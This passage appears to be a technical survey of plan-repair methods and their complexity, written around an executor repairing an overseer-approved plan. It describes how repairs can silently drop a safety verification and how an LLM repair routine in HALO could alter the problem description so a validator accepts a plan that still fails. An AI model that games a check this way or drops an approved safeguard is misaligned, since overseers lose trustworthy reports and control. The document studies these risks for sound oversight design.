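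Liberatore, in *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, treats the old plan as a hint that the planner may ignore. Deciding whether a new plan exists remains PSPACE-complete with the hint, even if the old and new problems differ in only one fact of the initial state. His proof takes any planning problem and adds a fact a and an action e, which requires a and achieves the whole goal in one step. In the old problem a is true, so the old plan is just e. In the new problem a is false and no action can make it true, so e can never be used and the planner must solve the planning problem he started with, without help from the old plan. Choosing a different old plan would not help, because Liberatore can also block every other action while a is true, so that the old problem has no other plan.

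The problem can become easier if the planner stores more than a plan. For problems that differ from the old one in at most a fixed number of facts, Liberatore shows that stored data of polynomial size can be enough to decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. There are few such problems (only 1,276 with 50 facts and at most two changes to the initial state), so the planner can work out the answers before execution, though this may take very long. The result covers only whether a plan exists, since the plans themselves may be too long to store.

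### Which limits make reuse tractable

de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, ask whether reuse becomes easy when the required change is small in some respect. They call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where k measures the size of the change, f may grow very fast, and c is a constant. The running time may explode as k grows, but for any fixed k it grows only moderately with the size of the whole problem.

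In the basic problem, the executor keeps the entire old plan and adds steps only before and after it. The steps before it must produce exactly the state the old plan originally started from. The added steps come from a given set of actions, and variables can have more than two values.

| What is small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of different actions available for the added steps | Yes |
| Number of variables and number of values those actions mention | Yes |
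| Number of added steps | No |
| Number of variables alone, or number of values alone | No |
| Number of added steps, with either variables or values | No |

The claim that no fast algorithm can find the closest repair rests on standard conjectures, much like the belief that SAT has no fast algorithm. Surprisingly, limiting the number of added steps doesn't help by itself. With 1,000 actions to choose from, there are a million ways to add two steps and 10¹⁵ ways to add five, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in general.

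If there are few different actions, the number of steps the planner adds does not need a limit. Each action always sets the same variables to the same values, so the resulting state depends only on which actions the executor performed and the order of their last occurrences. Five actions can lead to at most 326 states from any starting state, however often they are repeated. De Haan and colleagues suggest that repair after an execution failure may be tractable for this reason if limited resources leave few actions available. In the notation used for the server, every fact is either true or false, so limiting the number of facts that the added steps mention is also enough.

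De Haan and colleagues also consider adding steps in the middle of the old plan, with no requirement on its starting state. This problem is intractable even if all four quantities are small. In the proof there is only one action to insert, which turns a switch on. The old plan has many steps that work only if the switch is on, and it turns the switch off before each of them. The difficulty is in choosing where to insert the action.

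This proof depends on a convention that the server model does not use. In de Haan and colleagues' model, an action whose preconditions fail has no effect, and execution continues. Under the usual rule, a plan containing such an action is invalid, so a repair that keeps every old step must perform every one of them. The old steps then fully determine any changes to facts that the inserted steps never mention. If the inserted steps mention v facts and the old plan has n steps, a planner has to consider at most (n + 1)·2ᵛ combinations of a position in the plan and values for those facts, so insertion is tractable for small v. If the repair may also drop old steps, the planner again has to choose which ones, and that choice made the problem hard in the SAT construction.

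### The worst case and the typical case

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Unless the complexity classes coincide, no algorithm is fast on every problem, but many practical problems may still be easy. In its designers' tests, PRIAR saved 79% of the planning time on average. Nebel and Koehler (1993), in *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation*, consider this consistent with the hardness results because the tests were not designed to explore worst cases. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) also reports that, in earlier experiments, modification was somewhat more efficient on average than planning from scratch when the problems were similar.

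This average has less theoretical support. Bylander proved that modifying plans for similar problems is in some sense more efficient in the average case, but Nebel and Koehler consider his assumptions about which problems occur unrealistic.

Many fast systems also solve an easier problem than finding the closest repair. Derivational analogy, for example, reuses the decisions behind the old plan rather than its steps. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006) explain in *Case-based planning* that this method does not try to keep as much of the old plan as possible, so the proof that modifying a plan can be harder than planning from scratch does not apply to it. Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau show in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* that it can make the search space exponentially smaller. This helps an executor who needs a plan quickly, but it does not guarantee a small change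 for an overseer who wants one.

The experiments of Saetti and Scala are more relevant because they require the closest repair. They took problems from a planning competition and changed the initial state of each by performing one, two or five random actions, which gave 318 repair problems. With a simple search method and a limit of 30 minutes, they found the closest repair for 193 problems and an optimal plan from scratch for 181. With Delfi1, a stronger planner, the numbers were 222 and 243. So the closest repair can often be found within 30 minutes for problems of this size, but planning from scratch was also demanding here because it had to find an optimal plan, not just any plan. With the simple method, repair solved more problems than planning from scratch after one random action (75 against 60), but fewer after five (53 against 59).

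Nebel and Koehler advise against using conservative modification to save time. They accept it after an execution failure if keeping the old steps matters in itself, for example because dropping a planned step carries a penalty. Approval can also be a reason to keep the old steps, and keeping the change small then requires extra computation.

An executor that cannot do this much computation has to return an approximate answer. According to Saetti and Scala, earlier repair methods did not guarantee that their result was the closest, so "the closest repair" from such a method means the closest one its search found. The overseer can easily check how far a proposed repair is from the approved plan, but checking that no closer repair exists may require solving the whole problem again. A limit such as "at most three changed actions, otherwise ask" is therefore much easier to enforce than an instruction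 to make the smallest possible change.

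## Repairing a sequence of actions

A program that repairs a list of actions can edit the old plan until it works, remove some steps and plan the rest afresh, or turn the repair into an ordinary planning problem with costs. Only the last approach guarantees the closest repair. Even for the small server plan, the three approaches produce different repairs of the same failure.

### Editing the old plan until it works

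LPG, the planner that Fox and colleagues built on, uses local search. It starts with a flawed plan and improves it through small changes. A flaw is a precondition that nothing earlier in the plan makes true. At each step LPG picks a flaw and either inserts an action that supplies the missing fact or removes the action that needs it. Each insertion pushes the later actions back by one position. The plan is finished when it has no flaws.

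LPG normally starts with an empty plan. Its repair version, LPG-adapt, starts with the old plan, so the parts without flaws tend to survive. LPG chooses between possible changes by estimating how much work would remain after each one, and LPG-adapt also takes stability into account.

A simplified score shows how this works on the server plan. Suppose the score is the number of flaws plus the action distance from the approved plan, and lower is better. After the copy, the remaining steps are verify, switch and delete. Verification lacks scratch space, so there is one flaw and the score is 1. Three changes would deal with it:

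- Removing the verification leaves no flaws and a distance of 1, which gives R2.
- Inserting the extra disk also leaves no flaws and a distance of 1, which gives R3.
- Inserting a second deletion before the verification would free some space. But the traffic is still on the old server at that point, and the original deletion no longer has anything to delete. This leaves two flaws and a distance of 1, for a score of 3.

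The search makes one of the first two changes and stops because the plan now works. R1 has a better score, 0, but the search could reach it only through worse plans. It would have to insert the second deletion (score 3), insert a second switch before that (score 4), and then remove the original switch (score 2) and the original deletion (score 0). Local search programs usually accept some changes for the worse, and LPG-adapt can continue searching after it has found a working plan. It may find R1, but it can't show that no closer repair exists.

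Fox and colleagues found that LPG-adapt keeps more of the old plan than replanning does. This is a fairly low standard, because replanning ignores the old plan. Researchers could not measure how close LPG-adapt comes to the minimum change until a program could compute that minimum.

### Removing steps and planning the rest

Sometimes a repair has to remove old steps as well as add new ones. In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt give the example of someone who plans to drive to a meeting and finds a flat tyre. Adding a step to change the tyre would repair the plan. If there is no time for that, the driver has to replace the drive with a taxi ride.

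Their general template for plan repair allows for both. It treats an unfinished plan as a set of constraints, such as "the plan contains this action" or "this action comes before that one", and repeats four steps:

1. If no sequence of actions satisfies the constraints, report failure.
2. If the plan already solves the problem, return it.
3. Otherwise, either remove constraints or add some, and record the choice so as not to repeat it later.
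4. Choose one of the resulting plans and start again.

Many planners already add constraints, so the new part is deciding what to remove. A plan with 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ subsets of steps, far too many to try. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt therefore remove steps from the edges of the plan inwards, in groups they call removal trees. A forward tree starts with an action that depends on the current state. At height 2 it also includes the actions that depend directly on that one, at height 3 the actions that depend on those, and so on. A backward tree starts with an action that produces a goal or an unused effect, and grows by adding the actions that supply it. The program merges trees that overlap, so large enough trees cover the whole plan.

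For each tree of height 1, the program removes the tree's actions and uses the planner's own heuristic to quickly estimate how hard the rest of the plan would be to complete. Many heuristics can't handle a plan with holes in it, so the program turns each surviving piece into a single action with the preconditions and effects of the whole piece. The planner then tries to complete the most promising plan by only adding actions. If it can't complete any of the plans, the program moves on to trees of height 2, and so on until it has discarded the whole plan and is planning from scratch. *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) tested an earlier version that began by deleting all actions that had become impossible, for example because a truck was no longer available.

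On the server, each of the three remaining steps is a removal tree of height 1. If the program removes the verification, the other two steps already reach the goal, so the estimated remaining work is zero and the result is R2. Verification is the easiest step to lose because nothing else in the model depends on it. The same is true of many safety checks in planning models, so this method is risky when the overseer approved the plan because of such a check.

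The method searches for plans that are easy to complete, which may be neither short nor close to the old plan. In one example, a robot was going to carry a ball from A to B, but the goal changes to C. If the program keeps the trip to B, it only has to add three actions: pick up the ball again, move to C and drop it. If it removes the trip, it has to add four, because the robot must first return to A. The program therefore keeps the trip, which makes the plan six steps long instead of four. In this case the easier repair is also closer to the old plan, with an action distance of 3 instead of 5.

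Van der Krogt and de Weerdt built their method into a planner called VHPOP and tested it on over 250 problems. The problems involved a robot moving balls, rockets carrying passengers, and parcel deliveries, each with small changes to the initial state or the goals. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases, and VHPOP without the repair method failed to solve some of the robot problems within 200 seconds. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt also compared their method with GPG, an earlier repair program by Gerevini and Serina. The table gives the average computing time in milliseconds.

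| Problem set | Removal trees | GPG |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with balls | 55.7 | 175.8 |
| Rockets | 132.9 | 64.3 |
| Deliveries A | 78.1 | 182.4 |
| Deliveries B | 70 | 178.8 |
| Deliveries C | 89.5 | 357.3 |

The new method did particularly well when the only change was extra parcels to deliver. It could then leave the old plan intact and plan only the extra deliveries, whereas GPG first removed quite a few actions. But starting from the old plan can also mislead the search. In one delivery problem, the planner backtracked 228 times during repair, compared with 45 when planning from scratch.

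The repaired plans for the robot were slightly longer than new ones. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt did not report plan distances, so the experiments support repair as a way to save time but give little evidence of how much of an approved plan survives.

Other repair programs fit the same template. GPG keeps the steps at the start that can still run and the steps at the end that can still reach the goal, discards everything in between, and looks for a plan to bridge the gap. If it finds none, it widens the gap. On the server, it would discard the verification, find no gap to bridge, and also return R2. O-Plan, by contrast, never removes anything from the approved plan, so it cannot recover from failures that require dropping a step. When a later action needs an effect that has failed, O-Plan inserts a ready-made repair plan, such as one for changing a tyre. With a ready-made plan for a lack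 of space, it would produce R3.

### Turning repair into planning with costs

Saetti and Scala's *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced Resa, which translates repair into a planning problem with costs and guarantees the closest repair under Fox and colleagues' action distance. Any planner that can find a lowest-cost plan can do the search.

The rewritten problem has two phases. In the first, the planner builds a working plan. In the second, it pays for every old step that it left out. A free action ends the first phase, and after that the planner can no longer add real actions. The costs are as follows:

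| What the planner does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Uses an action from the old plan, up to the number of times it occurred there | 0 |
| Uses an action that was not in the old plan | 1 |
| Uses an old action more often than the old plan did | 1 |
| Abandons a step of the old plan | 1 |

To apply these costs, Resa adds bookkeeping facts. For every old action, a counter records how often the new plan has used it. If the old plan attached two disks, for example, the first two uses of that action add no cost and a third adds 1. Each old step i also gets a fact dᵢ, which becomes true when the planner either uses the step, at no cost, or abandons it, at a cost of 1. The new goal consists of the original goal and all the facts dᵢ, so the planner can't skip a step without incurring that cost.

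The new and extra actions together cost |π′ ∖ π|, and the abandoned actions cost |π ∖ π′|. The total is the action distance, so a lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem is a minimal-perturbation repair. In the earlier grid example, the closest route therefore costs 7.

The costs for the server, starting after the copy, are:

| Repair | Reused, cost 0 each | New, cost 1 each | Abandoned, cost 1 each | Total |
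|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | switch, delete, verify | none | none | 0 |
| R2 | switch, delete | none | verify | 1 |
| R3 | verify, switch, delete | attach extra disk | none | 1 |

A planner that finds a lowest-cost plan has to return R1. Like the action distance, the costs ignore order, so moving the verification to the end adds no cost. R1 is also the only order in which the three remaining steps can run, because verification needs the space that deletion frees, and deletion can run only after the traffic has moved.

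So the guarantee holds even though the executor deletes the old data before checking the new copy. If the overseer wants to prevent this, the model has to require the check before deletion. With *verified* as a precondition of deletion, neither R1 nor R2 can run, and Resa returns R3 at a cost of 1.

Saetti and Scala later added three variants. S-Resa uses the same copy of an action for new and extra uses, which makes the rewritten problem slightly smaller. It also lets the planner add a step at a cost when it could have reused that step at no cost, but this never happens in a lowest-cost plan. L-Resa avoids writing out a separate action for every combination of objects, which made the problem description more than a hundred times shorter in some of their tests. M-Resa accepts several old plans and finds the repair that is closest to any of them, which would suit an overseer who has approved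 a library of plans. The planner first chooses, at no cost, which old plan to adapt.

### How well Resa works in practice

Results in Saetti and Scala's 2025 experiments differed greatly between domains, which the totals given earlier don't show. Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and disrupted each with one, two or five random actions. The old plan was always the shortest one from the competition. They counted 694 repair problems in all.

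The table covers the 318 problems given to planners that guarantee a lowest-cost plan. The first four result columns give the number of problems solved by planning from scratch or by repair with Resa. A* is the simple search method mentioned earlier, which makes no estimate of the remaining work, and Delfi1 won the competition. The last two columns give the average distance from the old plan on the problems that Delfi1 solved both ways.

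| Domain (problems) | A*, scratch | A*, Resa | Delfi1, scratch | Delfi1, Resa | Distance, scratch | Distance, Resa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola (48) | 7 | 9 | 39 | 13 | 28.5 | 5.18 |
| Caldera (45) | 27 | 45 | 39 | 45 | 3.97 | 0 |
| Data-Net (48) | 24 | 48 | 39 | 48 | 8.85 | 1.82 |
| Nurikabe (42) | 36 | 38 | 36 | 18 | 14.92 | 3.67 |
| Settlers (30) | 22 | 26 | 25 | 27 | 8.88 | 2.08 |
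| Spider (51) | 29 | 16 | 29 | 34 | 37.5 | 10.4 |
| Termes (54) | 36 | 11 | 36 | 37 | 28.9 | 0.67 |

With either planner, repair solved more problems than planning from scratch in five of the seven domains. Where it solved fewer, the gap was often large, as with Delfi1 in Agricola.

Repaired plans were far closer to the old ones. Saetti and Scala say the distance was very often at least ten times smaller. In five of the domains, though, the average distance for Delfi1 was only 3.6 to 5.5 times smaller. The average distance after repair was below 1 in Termes and 0 in Caldera, where the old actions therefore still solved every problem, perhaps in a different order. Random actions evidently did little damage to many of the plans, so these results may not apply to disruptions that make a large part of a plan unusable.

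Larger disruptions favoured planning from scratch. With A*, repair still solved slightly more problems after two random actions (65 against 62) and fell behind only after five. With Delfi1, repair was ahead after one action (83 against 82) but behind after two (75 against 82) and five (71 against 79). Saetti and Scala suspect that more and more of the repair effort goes into reusing actions that no longer help.

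The comparison also depends on the software. In Saetti and Scala's 2022 experiments, which had the same number of problems in each domain, A* solved 118 problems from scratch and 189 with Resa. By 2025 Resa's advantage had fallen from 71 problems to 12, almost entirely because planning from scratch had improved. Delfi1's trouble with some repair problems also seems to come from the way it reads them. Saetti and Scala found that it spent a lot of time on preparation, although its search usually explored fewer possibilities than it did when planning from scratch. L-Resa's shorter descriptions helped in the domains where Delfi1 did worst, raising the number of problems solved from 13 to 16 in Agricola and from 18 to 26 in Nurikabe.

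Having several approved plans to choose from made the search harder. Delfi1 found the closest repair for 222 problems with one old plan, 196 with two and 181 with five.

Many planners return any working plan rather than searching for an optimal one. Resa can run on these planners, but the guarantee is then lost. Saetti and Scala tested it with Lama, one such planner, stopping at the first plan found. Lama solved 250 problems with Resa and 247 from scratch, and in six domains the repairs were closer to the old plans than the plans made from scratch. But in Termes, where the old plans were very long, the average distance was 1,028 after repair and 683 after planning from scratch. An executor that runs Resa on such a planner should therefore measure the result's distance from the old plan before reporting it as a small change.

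The 2025 experiments also included LPG-adapt. It can't handle actions whose effects depend on the state, which four of the seven domains contain, so only three domains allow a direct comparison with Resa on Delfi1:

| Domain | Solved, LPG-adapt | Solved, Resa | Distance, LPG-adapt | Distance, Resa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 16 | 13 | 110.0 | 18.0 |
| Data-Net | 48 | 48 | 4.94 | 1.85 |
| Termes | 54 | 37 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

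LPG-adapt solved 118 of these problems and Resa solved 98. In Termes, LPG-adapt's repairs were nearly as close to the old plan as possible, but in Agricola they were about six times as far from it as the closest possible repairs. An overseer who sees only LPG-adapt's result can't tell whether a much closer repair exists.

### Repair in language-model planners

Recent systems use language models to write plans, and many of these plans need repair before they work. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system in which a language model translates a task from ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then looks for a plan, and a separate program, VAL, checks whether the plan can run and reaches the goal. If the check fails, a small trained model chooses one of 21 routines to fix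 the problem description or the plan, and the planner and VAL run again.

Five of the routines repair the plan without a language model. They swap the objects that actions refer to, reorder actions, remove duplicate or useless ones, cut everything after the goal is reached, or have Fast Downward fill in missing parts.

These routines could produce all three repairs for the server, and VAL would accept them all. Reordering could move the first action to the end, turning verify, switch, delete into switch, delete, verify, which is R1. The routine that cuts off everything after the goal would then remove the verification and leave R2. Filling in the missing part with the extra disk would give R3.

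Most of these routines make small changes, but HALO does not look for the smallest. It stops at the first plan that VAL accepts or when it reaches its limit on the number of steps. Similarly, when training it, Mangannavar and colleagues discard every example run that did not end in a valid plan, and a run can pass this test whether it changed a single step or rewrote the whole plan.

VAL's approval also depends on a problem description that other routines can change. One uses a language model to add facts that seem missing from the initial state. If the original task mentioned free working space, this routine could put *scratch* back into the description. The approved plan would then pass the check again, although the server would still have no room for the verification. This matters less when HALO is drafting a plan, since a person can review the result. During execution, the description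 has to match the observed state, and the repair routines shouldn't be able to overwrite it.

*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, conference paper, May 2027) deals with language-model agents that have already failed at a long task. Its method, ReCore, represents the agent's work as a graph of decisions and their dependencies, searches for a small connected group of decisions to correct, and sends only that group to a language model.

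ReCore chooses the group based on how strongly errors spread through the graph. Errors in decisions can cause errors in dependencies, such as relying on the wrong observation, and vice versa. Song and Cai describe this with a 2 × 2 matrix and use its spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which errors grow at each step in the long run. For example, if each kind of error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step but adds 0.2 of its size to the other kind, the spectral radius is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Errors then grow by about 10% per step, even though each kind would die out without the other. ReCore looks for the group, within a maximum number of decisions, whose correction reduces this factor the most.

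In tests on artificial graphs, ReCore recovered as well as a language model that saw the whole graph, and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per successful repair. These tests provided error signals for the intermediate decisions, which a real agent may not have. ReCore also has no counterpart to VAL. In the simulations, the program corrects the selected errors and continues the run. Song and Cai suggest that a real agent could repeat the affected step or tool call.

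The limit on the size of the group restricts where ReCore intervenes, but not how much the new decisions differ from the old ones or how much the later steps change as a result. Neither ReCore's objective nor HALO's stopping rule measures the distance from an approved plan.

A system like HALO could add such a measure without a new planner, because Resa's output is an ordinary planning problem with costs. The system would have to keep the description of the goal and the actions fixed after approval, and use a planner setting that guarantees the lowest cost. For the server described in the table of actions, it would return R1.

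## Repairing a plan built from tasks and subtasks

In the server model, no action depends on the verification, so a repair program can move or drop it. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning provides another way to record that the overseer wants the verification. An HTN planner receives a task and methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. A repair then has to follow the methods as well as reach the goal.

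### A decomposition tree for the server

Each method applies to one kind of task and lists its subtasks, usually in a fixed order. It can also have preconditions of its own. The planner replaces each task with the subtasks of one of its methods until only actions remain. The record of these choices is a decomposition tree, and the actions at the ends of its branches form the plan. The approved server plan could have this tree:

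- migrate safely
  - secure the data
    - copy
    - check the copy
      - verify
  - change over
    - switch
    - delete

Suppose "check the copy" has two methods. One is only to verify the copy, and the other is to attach the extra disk and then verify the copy. The other three tasks have one method each.

A sequence of actions solves an HTN problem only if the executor can run it and the planner can derive it from the original task. R2 (copy, switch, delete) reaches the goal, but both methods for "check the copy" include verification, so no decomposition produces R2. R1 fails too, because it verifies after the changeover. R3 is valid because its only change is to use the other method for "check the copy".

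If that method did not exist, the hierarchy would rule out all three repairs. Some HTN planners can insert actions that no method lists, so they could still find R3. But they must keep every action the methods require, so they could not return R2.

### Why completed actions still matter

In classical planning, completed actions matter only because of the state they leave behind. *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) shows that considering only the state is not enough in HTN planning. In its example, a driver owes a toll for each road segment used in a city centre and pays on the way out. The methods add one payment per segment. No precondition or goal includes the payments, so only the hierarchy ensures that the driver pays.

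The original plan uses three segments and makes three payments. After the first segment, the driver finds the next road closed. A planner that starts again from there finds a detour of three segments with three payments. By the end of the detour, the driver has used four segments but paid for only three.

Höller and colleagues therefore require a repaired plan to begin with the actions already executed and to be a decomposition of the original tasks. Under this requirement, the detour includes four payments.

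This requirement can make repair very hard. In unrestricted HTN planning, no algorithm can always decide whether a solution with a given beginning exists. Even checking whether the methods can produce a given list of actions is NP-complete. The check is much easier if the executor also supplies the decomposition tree, so an overseer should ask for the tree along with the new plan.

### Three ways to repair the tree

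*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* covers three programs and uses the name REWRITE for the method of Höller and colleagues. Like Resa, REWRITE translates the repair into a new planning problem. It duplicates each executed action, allows each duplicate to run only in the action's original position, and gives the last duplicate extra effects that reproduce the disruption. All other actions must wait until the duplicates have run. For the server, the duplicate of "copy" makes *new* true and *scratch* false. An ordinary HTN planner then decomposes "migrate safely" from the top and finds R3.

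REWRITE keeps the executed actions but does nothing to preserve the rest of the old plan. It rebuilds the whole tree rather than working up from the point of failure. It can assign an executed action to a different method than before, as long as the new tree is valid from the initial state.

*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) presents SHOPFixer, which tries to change only part of the tree. While planning, SHOPFixer records causal links from each action to the later actions and methods that need its effects. When a disruption makes a fact false, it uses these links to find the first action or task affected, then restarts the search at the task directly above. In the server example, the first one affected is "verify", so SHOPFixer restarts at "check the copy", picks the other method and returns R3. If no method works there, it jumps back to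 an earlier choice that could have caused the problem, going up to the top of the tree if necessary. It never alters the record of what the executor has done.

The links can cause unnecessary replanning. Suppose a task needs someone at a monitoring station and two people are there. SHOPFixer may record a link to only one of them, and if that person leaves, it will replan a task that could have gone ahead.

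*Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* (Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, 2023) replaces the links with simulation. Its program, IPyHOPPER, simulates the rest of the plan until an action fails, finds a new decomposition for the task directly above that action, and continues the simulation. If no decomposition works, it tries the task one level up. In one example with twelve actions, the seventh fails and IPyHOPPER replaces it with two new ones. Actions eight to ten still work, but the eleventh needed something that only the seventh produced, so IPyHOPPER repairs that part as well. An earlier version of the program would have discarded everything after the seventh action.

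Zaidins and colleagues' approach works even when the methods and actions are ordinary program code without stated preconditions or effects. But the simulation checks only whether each action can run, whereas SHOPFixer also checks the preconditions of the methods above it. IPyHOPPER therefore accepts every repair that SHOPFixer accepts, as well as some that SHOPFixer rejects.

The difference can matter for safety. Suppose the overseer makes *verified* a precondition of the method for "change over", and someone alters the new copy after the check, so *verified* becomes false. SHOPFixer treats this as a failure. IPyHOPPER finds that "switch" and "delete" can still run, and the executor deletes the old data. To prevent this with IPyHOPPER, the overseer has to attach the precondition to the deletion itself.

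### The price of the strict definition

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER may restart a task after the executor has done part of it. Suppose "check the copy" had only its original method, but "secure the data" had another method that attached the disk, copied the data and verified it. Both programs could move up the tree to "secure the data" and return the plan "copy, attach extra disk, copy, verify, switch, delete". The first copy step then belongs to no task in the new tree. REWRITE rejects this plan because no decomposition of "migrate safely" contains two copy steps.

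Such rejections can be unreasonable. In *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*, Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues describe a traveller who takes a bus to the railway station and finds it closed. She could take another bus to the airport and fly, but REWRITE finds no repair because the rail method has a bus to the station, the air method has a bus to the airport, and no method includes both rides.

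The looser definition also has a drawback. If a driver abandons a task after using a toll road but before paying, the repaired plan omits the payment along with the rest of the task. Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues recommend the strict definition when the methods determine which sequences are correct, and the looser one when the exact sequence matters less. If the overseer has relied on the methods to protect an approved property, the strict definition is safer, even though the executor will have to stop and ask more often.

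### Tests of the three programs

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* tested the programs on planning problems about satellites that take images, rovers that collect data, and a factory that fills orders (the Openstacks domain). Each problem received 50 random disruptions, such as an instrument losing its calibration or a finished product disappearing. The time limit was 300 seconds.

| Domain (repair problems) | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
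|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (1,000) | all | all | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers (1,000) | 973 | 925 | 902 |
| Openstacks (1,500) | all | 1,455 | all |

Most of REWRITE's failures came from its definition of repair. In 91 of its 98 failures in the rover domain, it proved that no repair met the definition. In the satellite domain, an instrument that lost its calibration usually only needed to be calibrated again, but the methods allowed a second calibration only after an observation. REWRITE did better in Openstacks partly because the experimenters had added a "reset" action to keep the problems solvable.

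REWRITE was also the slowest in all three domains, since it had to plan everything again and reproduce the executed actions. IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on small problems. SHOPFixer did better on large ones, where its causal links saved more time than they took. All of IPyHOPPER's failures in Openstacks were timeouts.

The speed comparison is somewhat unfair to REWRITE. Höller and colleagues had not tried to make their method fast and had no runnable version, so the experimenters wrote one, which they could combine with only one planner, SHOP3. The experimenters also included the developers of the other two programs. None of this affects the proofs that some problems have no repair under the strict definition.

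The 2025 experiments did not measure how close the repairs were to the original plans. Goldman and colleagues had done so for SHOPFixer in 2020, in the same three domains and with ten disruptions per problem. They used normalized compression distance, which compares the lengths of compressed files. If C(x) is the length of plan x after compression and xy is the two plans written one after the other, the distance is

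NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance is close to 0 when the plans are nearly the same, because the second adds little to the compressed length, and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Unlike the action distance, this measure depends on order and treats replacing one truck with another as a smaller change than replacing a truck with a boat.

SHOPFixer's repaired plans were closer to the original plans than new plans were in all three domains, and repair was substantially faster than replanning. Goldman and colleagues also found that repairs were closer with a version of LPG they adapted to handle disruptions during execution, but LPG's repairs were clearly faster than replanning only in Openstacks. With the rovers, repair and replanning both took about 0.02 seconds on most problems, too little time to show a difference.

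Despite these results, SHOPFixer's repairs are not necessarily the closest possible to the original plan. SHOPFixer minimizes the part of the tree where the search begins, although Goldman and colleagues describe its repairs as minimal perturbations. When it repairs a task, it also loses the old decompositions of the tasks that follow under the same method, even if they still work. Similarly, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which adapts IPyHOPPER to travel itineraries, notes that reusing the tree does not guarantee the fewest edits. Repairing a low-level task may require twenty new actions when a different method higher in the tree would require only one.

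### Using levels to limit the executor's authority

A decomposition tree lets the overseer delegate repairs precisely. The overseer marks certain tasks, and the executor may choose new methods for these tasks and everything below them. If a repair requires a change higher up, the executor has to ask the overseer.

Dividing authority this way is an old idea in planning. *Authority Management* (Tate, 1993) describes a version of O-Plan with separate agents for assigning tasks, planning and executing. Each agent keeps an agenda, which can include requests from the agent above it and issues raised by the one below. An agent could use a marked tree to tell which issues it may settle itself.

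Enforcing the limit in SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER means stopping the search before it moves up past a marked task. REWRITE starts from the top, so the overseer would have to remove the alternative methods for all unmarked tasks before REWRITE plans. The executor would also need to apply the limit throughout execution. *R-HTN* (2026) describes a planner that checks before each action whether its remaining tasks need repair, and can then change the task list. Under such a limit, any change to the tasks the overseer assigned would require approval.

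If the overseer marks only "check the copy", the executor can switch to R3 without asking. R1 needs approval because it would change the order of the subtasks under "migrate safely". The action distance ranked the two repairs the other way around. Here the limit works better than a cap on the number of changed actions, because the tree records that the check belongs before the changeover.

The limit protects the check only because every method for "check the copy" includes verification. Suppose an engineer had added a method with no subtasks, so that the migration could continue when the check was impossible. R2 would then be a valid decomposition, and the executor could choose it without asking.

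Zaidins and colleagues tested IPyHOPPER on a simulated underwater robot that earns points for optional tasks. If no other method works for one of these tasks, the planner uses a method that does nothing. This is sensible when the task only earns bonus points, but it would be dangerous if the task were a safety check.

The overseer therefore has to review the methods as well as the plan. Five marked tasks with three methods each allow 243 combinations, and a method that can call its own task, like the driving methods in the toll example, can allow unlimited plans. Reviewing the methods one by one is easier than reviewing all these plans, but the people who wrote them may have considered only normal conditions. Bansod, Patra and colleagues warn in *HTN Replanning from the Middle* (2022) that replanning can fail or produce bad plans unless the methods work well in unexpected states.

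A change low in the tree can also affect tasks far outside its own branch. In a travel example from *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, an airline cancels a flight, and the traveller needs a new one to the same airport. Only the flight task changes, but the new flight lands after the last train to the hotel, so the next task fails too. IPyHOPPER would then repair that task. If the overseer has marked both tasks, the executor can change them without asking, and a series of small repairs like these can replace most of the plan.

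One safeguard is to require a new decomposition to produce the same end state as the old one. The late flight fails this test because the traveller arrives at a different time. R3 passes because the state after verification is exactly the one the overseer expected. But the test covers only facts in the model. If another team had reserved the extra disk for that night's backups, R3 would still pass even though it would make the backups fail.

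## Choosing between repair, replanning and stopping

One recent experiment compares the results of repairing and replanning on the same problems. A mathematical model is meant to determine when an executor should repair, replan or stop.

### A test on travel itineraries

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues took itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made some of the bookings unavailable. In 500 cases they removed one item. A valid itinerary still existed in 375 of these. In the other 125, the request required a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that the request was impossible. In another 200 cases they removed two or three items at once, and a valid itinerary still existed in all of them.

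They compared three strategies:

- **Full replanning:** a language model extracts the requirements from the request, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary without regard to the accepted one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** IPyHOPPER repairs the task tree behind the accepted itinerary, without a language model.
- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the accepted itinerary, using a method based on one called iTIMO.

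The results below are for the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash. A slot is one commitment in the itinerary, such as the hotel in a given city. The figures for edits and slots cover successful repairs only.

| | Replanning | IPyHOPPER | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item: correct outcome | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| One item: impossible requests refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One item: average edits | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
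| One item: slots kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Several items: repaired | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
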